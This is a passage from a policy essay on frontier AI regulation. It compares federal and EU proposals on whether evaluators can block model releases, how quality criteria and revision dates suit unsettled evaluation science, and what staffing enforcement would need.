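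People who agree that rules should come soon may still disagree about what the rules should do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that evaluators under the federal plan OpenAI published in June 2026 could not block a release. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. With three proposals on frontier AI before Congress in December, this difference matters at least as much as the timing. An unreliable test does limited damage if its result is only reported. It does more if the result can stop a release, because a false alarm can block a safe model and a false pass gives an unsafe one the government's approval.

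### Different problems need different remedies

Distinguishing between kinds of problem resolves some of this dispute. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sorts the unsolved problems at each stage of risk management into three types: scientists or engineers disagree, frontier AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or people agree on what to do but don't do it properly. The conflicts arise partly because most AI risk standards predate frontier models and were meant for systems with a narrow purpose.

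The paper leaves recording and reporting out of scope to keep the work manageable, so it gives no overall verdict on documentation. It notes in passing that developers have adopted system cards unevenly, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. It also cautions against treating a short list of problems as a sign of maturity, because it may only mean that few people have looked.

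Their three types are useful for the practices that the Code covers. The sorting below is an application of their categories, not their own finding:

| | Main type of problem | Example | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | People agree but don't do it | Developers leave out fields that everyone understands | A rule with a deadline |
| Evaluation | No scientific agreement | Nobody knows when to stop working on elicitation | Research, and shared tests to compare methods |
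| Thresholds | Conflict with established practice, and no scientific agreement | Companies name a dangerous ability but not how much risk they accept | Negotiation over acceptable risk, then better estimates |

The categories overlap. Tuning a model on the same questions that produce its final score is an evaluation problem, but everyone knows it is a mistake, so a rule against it could work now. However, a rule can't produce scientific agreement. If the EU required every developer to use "valid" elicitation, developers would keep using the same range of methods and justify each as valid.

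This suggests that both sides are partly right. Supporters of early rules tend to cite missing reports and absent evaluators, which are mostly failures to follow known practices, while those who want to wait tend to cite problems with measurement. The chapter covers both, so it is specific about who gets a report and when, but vague about what makes the report convincing.

### Setting quality criteria and revision dates

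The Code takes a middle course by setting the qualities a test must have, leaving the method to the developer, and requiring the company to revise its documents regularly. A signatory must reassess its safety framework at least every 12 months and generally has to update the Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months. The chairs recommended updating the Code itself regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases.

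Two years is a short time for a legal text, but at the current pace the length of task that models can complete would grow about 100-fold in that time. Quality criteria suit this pace better than fixed tests do, because a criterion such as "large enough sample sizes" will still make sense in 2028.

They take a lot of skilled work to enforce, though. A clerk can check whether a company ran a named test, but judging whether a test the company chose was valid takes an expert. METR's assessment of just one subject at one company, AI research at Anthropic, took about 27.5 staff-weeks. Assessing ten developers in that depth four times a year would take the AI Office 1,100 staff-weeks, or about 24 full-time people. If each of the four compulsory risks took as much work, it would need about 96.

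The chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, so the figure isn't absurd, and many reports wouldn't need such a thorough review. But the office would have to compete with AI companies for staff. The chairs complained about the Commission's recruitment rules and recommended following the example of AISI, which pays technical staff well above normal government salaries.

Other proposals also try to keep the rules flexible. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggests in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the leading laboratories should face requirements, which a technical body could tighten as new risks appear. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the company's work with the Appia Foundation, which writes open specifications meant to turn general standards into criteria that an assessor can apply. Both would move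 the detail, which still has to be written, into documents that are easier to change than a law.

The chapter has a device that could reduce the cost. For the question of who in a company is responsible for risk, it first states a general duty, then lists arrangements, such as a risk committee and an executive who isn't also in charge of products. A company that adopts everything on the list is presumed to have done its duty, and others may do it differently. The AI Office could treat evaluations the same way, with an expiry date. An entry might read as follows, with invented figures:

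> Until 30 June 2027, we will presume that a developer has met the elicitation requirement for a hacking benchmark if it allowed ten attempts per task, gave the model every tool that customers will get, tuned its prompts on separate tasks, and spent at least 15 working days doing so.

An official could check all of this from logs in an afternoon, and developers with a better method could still use and defend it. The risk is that most developers would stop work on day 15, whatever they had found, and that the list would lock in an outdated method, as critics of early rules fear. The expiry date limits the damage. If nobody renewed the entry, each developer would again have to justify its own method, which should give the companies a reason to help keep the list up to date.
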